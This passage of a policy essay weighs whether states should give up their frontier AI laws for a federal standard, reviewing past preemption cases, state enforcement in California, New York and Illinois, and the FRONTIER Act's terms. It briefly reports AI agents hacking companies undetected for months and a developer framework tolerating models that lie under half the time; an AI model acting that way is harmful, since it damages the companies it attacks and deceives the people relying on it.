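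Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, found that national banks made riskier loans after the exemption and had more defaults than other lenders. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), a programme for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School paid for the study, so the funder had an interest in the result. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported that national banks' share of subprime lending, meaning loans to people with weak credit, rose from 9 to 20 per cent between 2004 and 2007 in states whose stricter laws had previously bound them.

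Di Maggio and Kermani, economists with no stake in the dispute, found something similar in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2015). In states with predatory-lending laws, they compared counties where national banks had a large market share with counties where they had a small one. Preemption seems to have raised annual lending by about 10% where national banks were strongest. House prices there rose faster in the boom and then fell harder. But independent mortgage companies, which states could still regulate, made many of the worst loans, so preemption did not cause the financial crisis by itself.

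Congress corrected this in July 2010, six and a half years after the OCC's rule, by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. The act required the OCC to consider state consumer finance laws one at a time and to override only those that prevented or significantly interfered with a bank's exercise of its powers. It also ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules state attorneys general can enforce.

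DeBold, in a paper on predatory lending, judged that the act's mortgage provisions mostly repeated protections that many states already had. In those states, borrowers at national banks had waited six years to regain roughly the protections they had lost. The new bureau still needed staff and money, but in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut the limit on its funding almost in half.

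### Spam and food labels

California passed a law in 2003 that would have made advertisers get permission before sending commercial email and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, but the federal CAN-SPAM Act took effect that day and overrode most of it, along with parts of the spam laws in more than 30 other states.

Under the federal act, companies could email anyone until that person opted out. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and email providers could sue violators, but recipients could not. States kept only their bans on false or deceptive messages.

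The FTC made a real effort to enforce the federal spam law, bringing about 20 cases in the first two years and writing several rules. In 2006 Congress made it easier for the commission to work with foreign agencies. But most spam came from people who ignored the law or were hard to reach, and better filters probably did more to clear inboxes than the law did. California's law might not have stopped those senders either.

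Officials enforced the act, but neither the FTC nor Congress has strengthened its modest standard. The FTC reviewed its spam rule in 2019 and left it unchanged. Nearly 23 years after the act passed, Congress still has not required companies to ask permission before emailing people.

After Congress overrode Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food, neither Vermont nor the federal government required them for five and a half years. Vermont's requirement took effect in July 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed the law that overrode it and promised a national standard. Federal officials finished writing that standard in December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022.

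Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the federal standard as far weaker than Vermont's, but they note that most experts saw no additional risk in these foods. The delay probably harmed few people. But a gap that long in frontier AI rules would span several generations of models.

### Two temporary bans that became permanent

An expiry date limits the damage from a neglected law only if Congress lets preemption expire. GAAIA's preemption clause was to last three years, and two earlier laws with similar limits suggest that industry would fight hard to renew it.

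In 1996 Congress tightened the rules for credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. It also barred states, until 1 January 2004, from making their own rules on several subjects, including how quickly bureaus must investigate disputes and how banks share customer data with related companies. In December 2003, four weeks before the bar was due to expire, President Bush signed a law that made it permanent.

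Consumer advocates won new protections in exchange for national rules. Lenders badly wanted to keep those rules, and the approaching deadline gave Congress a chance to ask for more. The 2003 law gave everyone a free credit report each year from each national bureau, a right that seven states had already created. It also let victims of identity theft place fraud alerts on their files.

Officials were slow to carry out other parts of the law. Rules on the accuracy of information lenders send to credit bureaus took effect only in 2010. A later FTC study found that about one person in twenty had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. Meanwhile, courts cut back a California law that had let customers stop banks from sharing their data with related companies.

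The Internet Tax Freedom Act shows a slower route to the same result. It barred states from adding new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Congress kept extending it:

- October 1998: three years.
- November 2001: two more years, after the ban had lapsed for about five weeks.
- December 2004: until November 2007, after a lapse of 13 months that Congress covered retroactively.
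- October 2007: seven more years.
- 2014 and 2015: a series of short extensions, mostly in spending bills.
- February 2016: permanent, as part of a trade law.

The 1998 act set up a commission to study a lasting policy, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations. Congress renewed the ban anyway, since letting it end would have looked like a vote for taxing the internet. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so at first, but the 2016 law ended that exception in mid-2020.

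Both expiry dates forced Congress to vote, which gave the states' defenders a chance to bargain, but they won significant concessions only in credit reporting. The difference matters for AI because companies would concede less for a renewal if they expected Congress to grant it anyway.

### Where federal officials followed through

Before Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, state officials had doubts like those about trading state AI authority for a federal law. Food companies wanted one national label, but the officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote strict rules that the states could enforce but not change, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.

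The act also guarded against delay. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) missed a two-year deadline, its proposed rules would take effect automatically. The agency published its final rules about two months late, and the labels became mandatory in May 1994. For six older labelling requirements, preemption could not begin until a study had examined whether the FDA was carrying them out adequately. Senator Blackburn asked Congress for something similar in 2025, when she called for federal protection before preemption.

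The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is the best example of a law that kept up with technology. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Congress told the FTC to write the details by rule. In 2013 the commission expanded the definition of personal information to include photos, location data and the identifiers that track people across websites. In 2025 it added biometric data and required companies to get separate consent before passing most children's data to others. Trump's FTC let the 2025 update take effect, although commissioners had approved it in the last week of Biden's term.

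Penalties under the children's law have been large. In 2022 the maker of Fortnite agreed to pay $275 million, while the FTC's biggest penalty under CAN-SPAM by 2024 was about $3 million. State attorneys general can also enforce the children's law in court. The law has benefited from both parties' support for its cause, and it overrides only inconsistent state laws, so the states gave up much less than they would under the AI trade. Even so, the FTC could not change the age limit, which was written into the statute and was still 13 a quarter of a century later.

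Vehicle safety is a better test because a 1966 law bars states from setting their own safety standard for any feature of new cars that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. Federal officials issued the first standards within months. Federal researchers later estimated that vehicle safety technologies, many of them required by these standards, saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

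In 1981, under Reagan, even this agency cancelled one of its most important rules, which required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that officials had not justified the decision. The agency issued a new requirement the next year, and in 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory. Drivers benefited because a rich company also wanted fewer injuries. Courts are much less willing to make an agency bring enforcement cases than to block an unjustified repeal, so a lawsuit like State Farm's could protect a frontier AI rule from repeal but might do little if officials ignored it.

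These agencies did well for partly different reasons, but each had a clear mission to protect the public and could write detailed rules without returning to Congress. Outsiders could also act if the agency didn't. The OCC had few of these advantages. Its mission was to keep banks sound, and no other regulator was allowed to supervise them.

### The historical case for going step by step

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, looked at technologies from aviation to nuclear power and found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area. It usually overrides state law in part and supplies a federal rule in its place. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. That requirement would not have helped against the OCC, because a federal rule can exist while officials do little to enforce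 it.

Some argue that differing state laws justify preemption only if the industry also serves a national market, where companies gain more from uniform rules than people lose by giving up local choice. Car emissions show that a single rule isn't always necessary. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek permission to set stricter ones, and carmakers adapted to two standards. That arrangement also depended on Washington, and in 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of California's permissions.

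In September 2025 they applied their test to AI and found that it favoured federal rules for developing models, starting with national security and perhaps transparency, although they thought state experiments could still be useful for a while. They also warned supporters of preemption that federal regulators can be too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and critics accuse it of slowing innovation. Its inspectors are evidence that federal agencies do not always neglect their duties.

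Bullock draws a firmer rule from much the same history: Congress should preempt only narrow kinds of state law, and only after the federal government has decided how it wants to regulate. Cities were the main regulators of early electric power, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts ruled that states could not regulate electricity sales across state lines, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put wholesale sales between states under federal control and left retail sales to the states.

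In 1978 Congress similarly stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes because it wanted competition to set them. By then federal and state governments had regulated air travel for decades. The law did not change state rules on airport zoning, pilot licences and liability for damaged luggage.

Bullock does not object to preemption that leaves a well-understood subject unregulated, if Congress has decided that nobody should regulate it. He counts the internet tax ban as an example. Otherwise, he wants federal law to override state law only on the subjects it regulates. By that standard, a federal law on AI whistleblowers and frontier transparency could override state laws on those two subjects, but should leave self-driving cars to the states. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause is close to this standard.

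He acknowledges some good arguments for moving faster. Bad state laws can become entrenched as easily as bad federal ones, and a polarised Congress may not be able to pass preemption in small pieces. The second point is also a problem for his step-by-step method, which works only if Congress keeps returning to the subject. Congress took 40 years to overhaul TSCA. Matching the scope of preemption to the scope of the federal law also doesn't make officials enforce that law.

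### How far can these cases be trusted?

The table shows how long it took for federal protection to improve, and why it did.

| Law or rule | Time until a major improvement | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA (1976) | 40 years | State chemical laws that industry wanted to limit |
| Credit reporting preemption (1996) | 7 years | The approaching end of preemption |
| Children's privacy rule (2000) | 13 years | The FTC's power to rewrite its own rule |
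| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | None after nearly 23 years | |
| Bank lending preemption (2004) | 6½ years | The financial crisis |

None of these improvements came within three years, the length of GAAIA's preemption. That suggests q, the chance that Congress strengthens the law in that period, should be below 0.3. With a lower q, federal enforcement must be more reliable for the trade to be worthwhile. Three years is a short time for states as well, but New York and Illinois both improved on California's frontier law within one year.

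The first row should worry supporters of the trade most. Companies accepted a stronger federal chemicals law because states kept passing their own. A federal ceiling on frontier AI laws would remove most of that pressure, and reformers would have to hope for a crisis or a willing agency.

The record on enforcement is much more mixed. Federal officials neglected existing chemicals and predatory loans, made a fair attempt to police spam, and did well on children's privacy, food labels and cars. These cases are not a random sample, and scholars have more reason to study a disaster than a law that works, so counting successes and failures would not give a usable estimate of p. Enforcement could also be easier or harder for frontier AI than it was in these cases. A handful of large developers should be easier to watch than thousands of spammers, but frontier AI changes every few months, unlike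 the chemicals the EPA regulates.

An advocate can fairly cite this history to argue that Congress is slow to repair a weak law and that temporary preemption may well outlast its deadline, but the history does not support the broader claim that federal officials will ignore whatever law Congress passes.

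## Are the states' own laws more dependable?

A poor federal enforcement record is a reason against the trade only if the states would enforce their own laws better. If California, New York and Illinois would also neglect their frontier AI laws, they would give up little by accepting a federal ceiling. All three laws are new, so the enforcement systems the states have set up are more informative than their short record of using them.

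### Who enforces the three laws

New York has the most complete enforcement system. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, gives most of the routine work to an office in the Department of Financial Services, a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers. The office registers large developers, reads incident reports and can write rules, including new reporting requirements. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must pay the department's costs, whereas GAAIA made such fees optional.

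New York is only now staffing its enforcement of the RAISE Act. The department opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and said she was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also handle online scams, intimate images and chatbots that talk to suicidal users, which will leave its lawyers less time for the act.

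In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general seeks any fines, according to a copy of the statute from the law firm Sidley. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, was still discussing basic choices such as how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the emergency office, so the state is finding at least some people who know the subject.

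Unlike New York's officials, California's have no general power to write rules. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Illinois also relies on its attorney general for enforcement, and Bullock notes that its statute does not explicitly give any agency the power to write rules.

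The fines are small relative to these developers' revenue. New York counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the top fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity probably deters these companies more than the fines do.

Critics of state regulation can cite a November survey by an association of state technology chiefs, which StateScoop also reports. Three-quarters of the respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56 per cent had no dedicated AI budget. But the survey was mostly about how states manage their own use of AI, so it is weak evidence about the lawyers who would sue a developer.

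### What the states have done so far

California has gone furthest. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

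Attorneys general from eight other states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, arguing that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

These cases are good evidence that state officials will take on a leading developer. They are weaker evidence that the frontier laws matter, because the eight suits rely on ordinary consumer protection law, and much of Bonta's allegation could too. The FRONTIER Act would leave such general laws in place, so the states could bring many of the same cases after the trade.

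Outsiders can't yet tell how well developers obey the reporting duty. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency office's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. New York's is due a year later.

### How a thin document can comply

New York's list of subjects for a safety framework, which closely follows California's, has ten items, and a company can cover all ten in a few vague paragraphs. On outside evaluators, for example, one developer might promise that an independent laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release, while another might write that it works with third parties where appropriate. Both statements cover the item. But because a developer breaks the law when it fails to follow its own framework, only the first gives the attorney general something to enforce. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason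 to prefer the second.

xAI's framework, which Bullock calls "barebones", falls well short of what its competitors usually publish. Precise numbers don't necessarily help, either. The framework that xAI published in August 2025, before California's law took effect, did set a limit on dishonesty, but the limit was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. California's law sets no minimum standard that would rule this out.

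New York's act requires somewhat more than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it only to describe its approach. From January 2027, James could argue in court that a cursory framework breaks New York law, and the Department of Financial Services could try to write a rule on how much detail is required. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could police software companies in California as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

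John Bailey defends the general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. That is a real gain, but mainly with companies that have made serious commitments.

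### Auditors who need the client's business

Illinois's outside audits may not expose empty documents, because auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. Even without corruption, strict firms would lose clients to more lenient ones over several years. The Illinois statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are few settled standards for auditing frontier AI. According to Bullock, the main restraint is a developer's fear that, after a disaster, a court would hold its choice of a lenient auditor against it.

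An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such incentives matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In the two-year experiment, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI company's safeguards is much harder than measuring pollution, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch.

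California has begun to build its own version of GAAIA's licensing system for auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a system for approving independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the verification organisations and until December 2027 to do the groundwork for regulating auditors. Bullock may well be right that Illinois can't run a complicated auditing programme, but California is going to try to run one.

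### Softer bills, then second attempts

Lobbyists can weaken a bill in a state capital as well as in Congress. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, the law firm Davis Polk says.

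The final version has no ban on risky releases. Its maximum fines are a tenth of those the legislature first approved, and its duties start in January 2027 instead of 90 days after enactment.

California's law has a similar history. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before he signed it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the stronger state bills have tended to fail, while modest ones that match companies' existing practices have become law.

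The states have returned to the subject quickly, though. Two years after the veto, Newsom ordered officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from the bill he had rejected, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In November his administration went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that:

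- the state set baseline safety standards, so that companies no longer write their own;
- independent testers check models throughout training and use;
- officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

State-set standards would largely solve the problem of thin frameworks. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide what to do with them. The recommendations are still evidence that states will keep adding to their frontier laws if Congress lets them.

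### Federal lawsuits

The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, a threat that a federal law would not face. The order that created the task force does not itself override any state law, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, so the department would have to persuade a judge.

Developers are likely to argue that frontier laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Developers could use the same argument against a federal transparency law, so it gives little reason to prefer a federal law to state ones. They are also likely to argue that state laws place too great a burden on commerce across state lines, a constitutional limit that applies only to states. New York's act,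 for example, covers models that companies train elsewhere but operate partly in New York. In 2023 the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by upholding a California law that applied to pork from pigs raised in other states.

A state may also back down before it loses in court, as Colorado did when xAI sued. But California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal appeals circuits, so a challenger that won in one would still face the other two states' laws unless the Supreme Court took up the question.

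### Bullock's case for a law that starts weak

Even someone who expects weak federal enforcement at first might want a federal law for what it could become. Bullock makes this argument in five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If so, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to carry it out, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is responsible for national security.
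4. A government can't build the ability to do such work in days or even months.
5. It should therefore start now.

The events of 2026 make the first two steps easy to accept. Newsom's September order cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that hacked companies, sometimes undetected for months. People can want a government that is ready for worse without being sure that worse will follow.

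The third step is right about some kinds of work, since a state can't run classified tests with the NSA, use export controls or negotiate with other governments. But much of Bullock's point about expertise concerns federal agencies in general, which have decades of practice at writing complicated rules, while CAISI itself is tiny. States also have ways to make up for their size. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

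California has a further advantage because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to Newsom's order. If the legislature adopted the shutdown power, an order to one of these companies could in practice take a model offline everywhere, though the company would surely challenge it.

The fourth step is well supported, and it also applies to the states. New York enacted its law in December 2025 and was still hiring lawyers to enforce it eleven months later.

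The fifth step is the doubtful one, because an agency doesn't necessarily gain the capacity to do a job when Congress assigns it. Trump's officials kept up CAISI's testing, which served national security, but tried to dismiss most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff. If Congress passed a frontier law, the present Commerce Department would therefore probably hire more scientists who can test models for dangerous abilities. It would be less likely to write good rules on auditors or hire investigators to check whether developers follow their own safety plans.

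A regulator can also keep its expert staff but have them check less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a large expert staff, but it is proposing rules that would reduce its own oversight of reactors and radioactive materials, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration's Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry* (2026). Bonta opposes the changes, and supporters of nuclear power would describe them more favorably.

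Unwilling officials can do lasting damage, too. If the Commerce Department wrote weak auditing rules in 2027, its next secretary would need a long time to replace them, and companies that had adapted to the weak rules would object.

The history of the Clean Air Act supports Bullock's further point that officials could use a neglected statute once they had the political will. Congress passed the main part of the act in 1970. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that it covered greenhouse gases, and in 2010 the EPA used it to limit emissions of them from new cars, although Congress had passed no climate law of that kind. But the Clean Air Act had no expiry date. If Congress had passed GAAIA early in 2027, its main powers would have expired about a year after the next president took office.

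The statute could prove useful sooner if another incident changed the minds of officials already in office, as Mythos did.

### The arithmetic when states are unreliable

In the earlier example, refusing the trade was worth 10 points and accepting it was worth 13p, where p is the chance of federal enforcement. If states enforce their laws only 60 per cent of the time, refusing is worth 6 points, and the value of p needed to justify the trade falls from 0.77 to 0.46.

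That is a large change, and a person who doubts the states as much as Washington should take it seriously. But xAI's thin framework doesn't justify using the lower figure, because even perfect enforcement of California's law would leave the framework unchanged. The law's requirements are weak, and the example already accounts for that by valuing the existing state laws at 4 points and the federal law at 10.

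Having three states also makes total failure less likely. If each had an independent 0.6 chance of enforcing its law, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. A developer usually publishes one safety framework for the whole country, so enforcement by one state could provide much of the benefit. The trade would then break even at about 0.72. The true figure should be somewhat lower, because the three laws aren't interchangeable. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes them as parts of what looks like a coordinated set, in which Illinois supplies the audit requirement. California can't enforce that requirement if Illinois neglects it. The states' chances also aren't independent, because one Supreme Court ruling could weaken all three laws.

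The model can represent Bullock's argument as a bonus for federal capacity, which the public gets even if officials don't enforce the law. The table shows the break-even chance of federal enforcement with no bonus and with a bonus of 2 points, another invented figure.

| Chance that states enforce | No capacity bonus | Bonus of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

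If the states are unreliable and the trade adds real federal capacity, it is worth making even if Washington will probably fail to enforce the law for now. But the 2 points for added capacity should count in the trade's favor only if Congress would not build that capacity without preemption. If Congress would fund a larger CAISI anyway, the public gets those 2 points even without the trade, and the break-even chances return to those in the middle column.

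## Which terms in a federal bill could take the place of trust?

A well-drafted bill can reduce the need to trust Washington by letting someone else act when federal officials don't. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has some terms that do this. But its sponsors left out the three-year limit on preemption and the authorised budget, two parts of GAAIA that gave some protection against poor follow-through.

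### Lawsuits by the states

Letting state attorneys general enforce the law most directly addresses the fear that federal officials will ignore it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow state attorneys general to seek up to $1 million per violation and a court order making the developer comply. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that published its safety plan 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

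Before suing, a state attorney general must opt in under regulations that the new Under Secretary of Commerce "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, the states would have to persuade a judge that they could sue anyway. The sponsors could fix this problem by granting the right to sue in the statute itself. GAAIA had much the same weakness.

As under GAAIA, the Justice Department could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations. The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient settlement that a judge approved would probably end the state's case too. A time limit on the pause would help, as would letting both cases proceed.

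Federal car safety law offers stronger protection because it lets a state keep its own standard if it is identical to the federal one. A federal frontier AI law could likewise let California enforce an identical duty under its own law, where the Justice Department could not halt the case. Companies would still have to follow only one set of rules.

The July bill may already let states impose duties that copy federal ones, since it bars them only from imposing "new substantive obligations" and a copied duty is arguably not new. But the sponsors' summary lists the three state frontier laws as targets. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, gives a third reading, that the clause stops states from passing new laws. The sponsors would need to define "new".

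Reliable state enforcement of the federal law would greatly change the earlier arithmetic. Suppose federal officials have a 0.5 chance of enforcing the law and states, acting independently, have a 0.6 chance. The chance that at least one of them enforces it is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. With a 0.3 chance that Congress later strengthens the law, the trade is worth 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 points, against 6 for refusing it. If states always enforced the federal law, the trade would be worth 13 points, against 10 for refusing it, even if Washington did nothing to enforce it.

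Drift would still be a problem. If the chance of later state laws is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and states always enforce the laws they pass, refusing the trade is worth 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 points. In that case, even perfect enforcement of the federal law would not justify the trade.

### When preemption begins

Neither GAAIA nor the July bill delays preemption until the federal system is working. If the July bill became law on 1 February 2027, events would run like this:

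- 1 February 2027: states lose the power to enforce their frontier laws.
- 31 July 2027: the Under Secretary's three sets of rules are due, along with a channel for incident reports.
- 1 February 2028: large developers must publish safety plans and hire auditors to check that they follow them.
- One year after the Under Secretary licenses the first outside verifier with room for a client: the very largest developers must have hired a licensed verifier to judge whether their plans are good enough.

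From the start, developers would have to publish a report with each new model. But for a year no law would require a safety plan, and for up to six months there would be no official channel for reporting a dangerous incident. New York's duties would have been in force for about a month.

The last item has no fixed date because the July bill sets no deadline for the first licence. GAAIA gave developers one year to hire a licensed auditor, even if none existed by then. That was clumsy, but it gave companies a reason to press the government to issue licences. Under the July bill, a company that dislikes outside scrutiny benefits from any delay in licensing.

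Under delayed preemption, state laws would stay in force until the federal rules took effect and the first verifiers had licences. An administration that wanted a single national standard would have to build the federal system to get one. But officials might rush out weak rules to trigger preemption and lose interest afterwards.

Congress could guard against later neglect by returning power to the states automatically. The 2016 chemicals law does this on a small scale: its pause on new state restrictions ends if the EPA misses its deadline for finishing a review. A frontier AI law could lift preemption whenever required rules were overdue, no verifier held a licence, or funding fell below a stated amount.

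The conditions for returning power to the states would have to be facts that a judge could check. If the Commerce Secretary decided whether the department had done its job, the states would still have to trust Washington. The states would also need permission to pass standby laws, because the July bill bars them from adopting covered rules as well as enforcing them. And they might have closed their enforcement offices by the time they got their power back.

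Officials could avoid triggering a return clause by publishing rules on time and licensing one lenient verifier, even if they never took a developer to court. Congress could add a condition about enforcement, but a low number of cases might mean either that officials were idle or that companies were obeying the law.

### When preemption ends

A sunset clause limits the harm from both neglect and drift. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article introducing GAAIA, Obernolte and Trahan wanted a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". But their draft ended the federal duties and preemption on the same day, so Congress would have had to renew them together or lose both.

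The July bill has no sunset, which makes the federal duties more secure but also means the states would not regain their authority until Congress voted to return it. That is a serious loss for anyone worried about drift, and the narrower preemption clause only partly makes up for it.

Ball's 2025 proposal handled this better by letting preemption lapse while the federal duties continued, so companies that wanted preemption renewed would have had to offer something in return. But Congress made two earlier temporary bans on state action permanent, so a sunset gives the states only a chance to bargain.

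### Deadlines, money and an office with one line of text

The July bill requires more of officials than GAAIA did. GAAIA let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans but didn't require it to. The July bill requires such rules within 180 days and a review of them every year. It also sets the same deadline for the rules on licensing verifiers.

If the Under Secretary missed a deadline, someone harmed by the delay could ask a federal court to order that the rules be issued. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that judges can compel only a specific step that the law requires, so a judge could order overdue licensing rules but could not make officials investigate developers energetically. Finding a plaintiff might also be hard, because the companies would rarely sue and a member of the public would struggle to show a personal injury. A clause letting states sue over missed deadlines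 would make it easier to find one.

A default rule, like the one Congress wrote for food labels in 1990, would work faster than a lawsuit. A frontier law could apply New York's or Illinois's requirements nationally until the Under Secretary replaced them with federal rules. Developers would then have their own reasons to want those rules finished.

The bill contains some duties that need little from federal officials. The best example is the yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety plan, because the auditor needs no federal licence. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. A state that had managed to opt in could sue a company that skipped the audit, even if the Under Secretary's office were vacant.

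That office has a weak legal basis. The LessWrong post points out that a single line in the definitions creates it, although most of the law's administration would depend on the office. The bill sets no deadline for filling it. The Commerce Secretary makes the appointment, so the Senate would vote on the choice only if the sponsors changed the text. One vacancy could hold up the rules, the licences and the states' right to opt in.

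The funding is also less secure. The July bill drops the $100 million a year and the wider fees that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June. It authorises no sum, and the fees it requires from large developers cover only the cost of registering them.

Compulsory fees that the office could spend directly would protect the law if Congress refused to fund it, but an administration could still refuse to hire anyone, or try to dismiss the staff, as Trump's officials did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

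The July bill does more to guard against favouritism. Before issuing a final order suspending a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to make written findings of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made new findings. The company could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Congress would receive every order within three days.

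This would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The government could not have used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model on that ground, though it could perhaps have done so by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even when a licensed verifier reports an imminent danger.

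### What did "specifically regulating the development" mean?

If a federal bill preempts state laws only on the subjects it regulates, the states lose less if the federal law fails. GAAIA's sponsors thought they had written a limited clause, but readers disagreed about which state laws were "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the clause could displace several state laws, including the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner, however, reported that the bill would not override state laws such as the one Illinois had just passed.

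Bullock explained that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", but broader than the wording in the federal spam act, which overrides a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" the subject.

Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In a 2012 case about meat, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and argued that banning sales was different from regulating operations. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated. He thought courts might similarly strike down a chatbot law if companies could realistically obey it only by retraining their models.

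Out of Control, the newsletter that accused Bullock of dropping the word "model", replied that even his test would cover few laws. Idaho's chatbot law, for example, requires protocols for users who talk about suicide. A company can comply by adding filters, instructions and links to crisis services around a model that someone else trained. The newsletter also noted that a Texas law Bullock considered doomed allows no civil penalty over an undeployed AI system.

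The newsletter has the stronger argument on chatbots and hiring tools, because the draft expressly protected state laws on products that incorporate a model. But it relied partly on the claim that only a few companies develop frontier models. GAAIA defined developers much more broadly, to include anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular purpose), as many ordinary software companies do. A state negotiating over the clause could not have known how much authority it was giving up.

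### How well does the July clause match?

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the July bill matches preemption to the functions federal law takes over. The bill's list of three subjects is far clearer than GAAIA's wording, but the match is imperfect.

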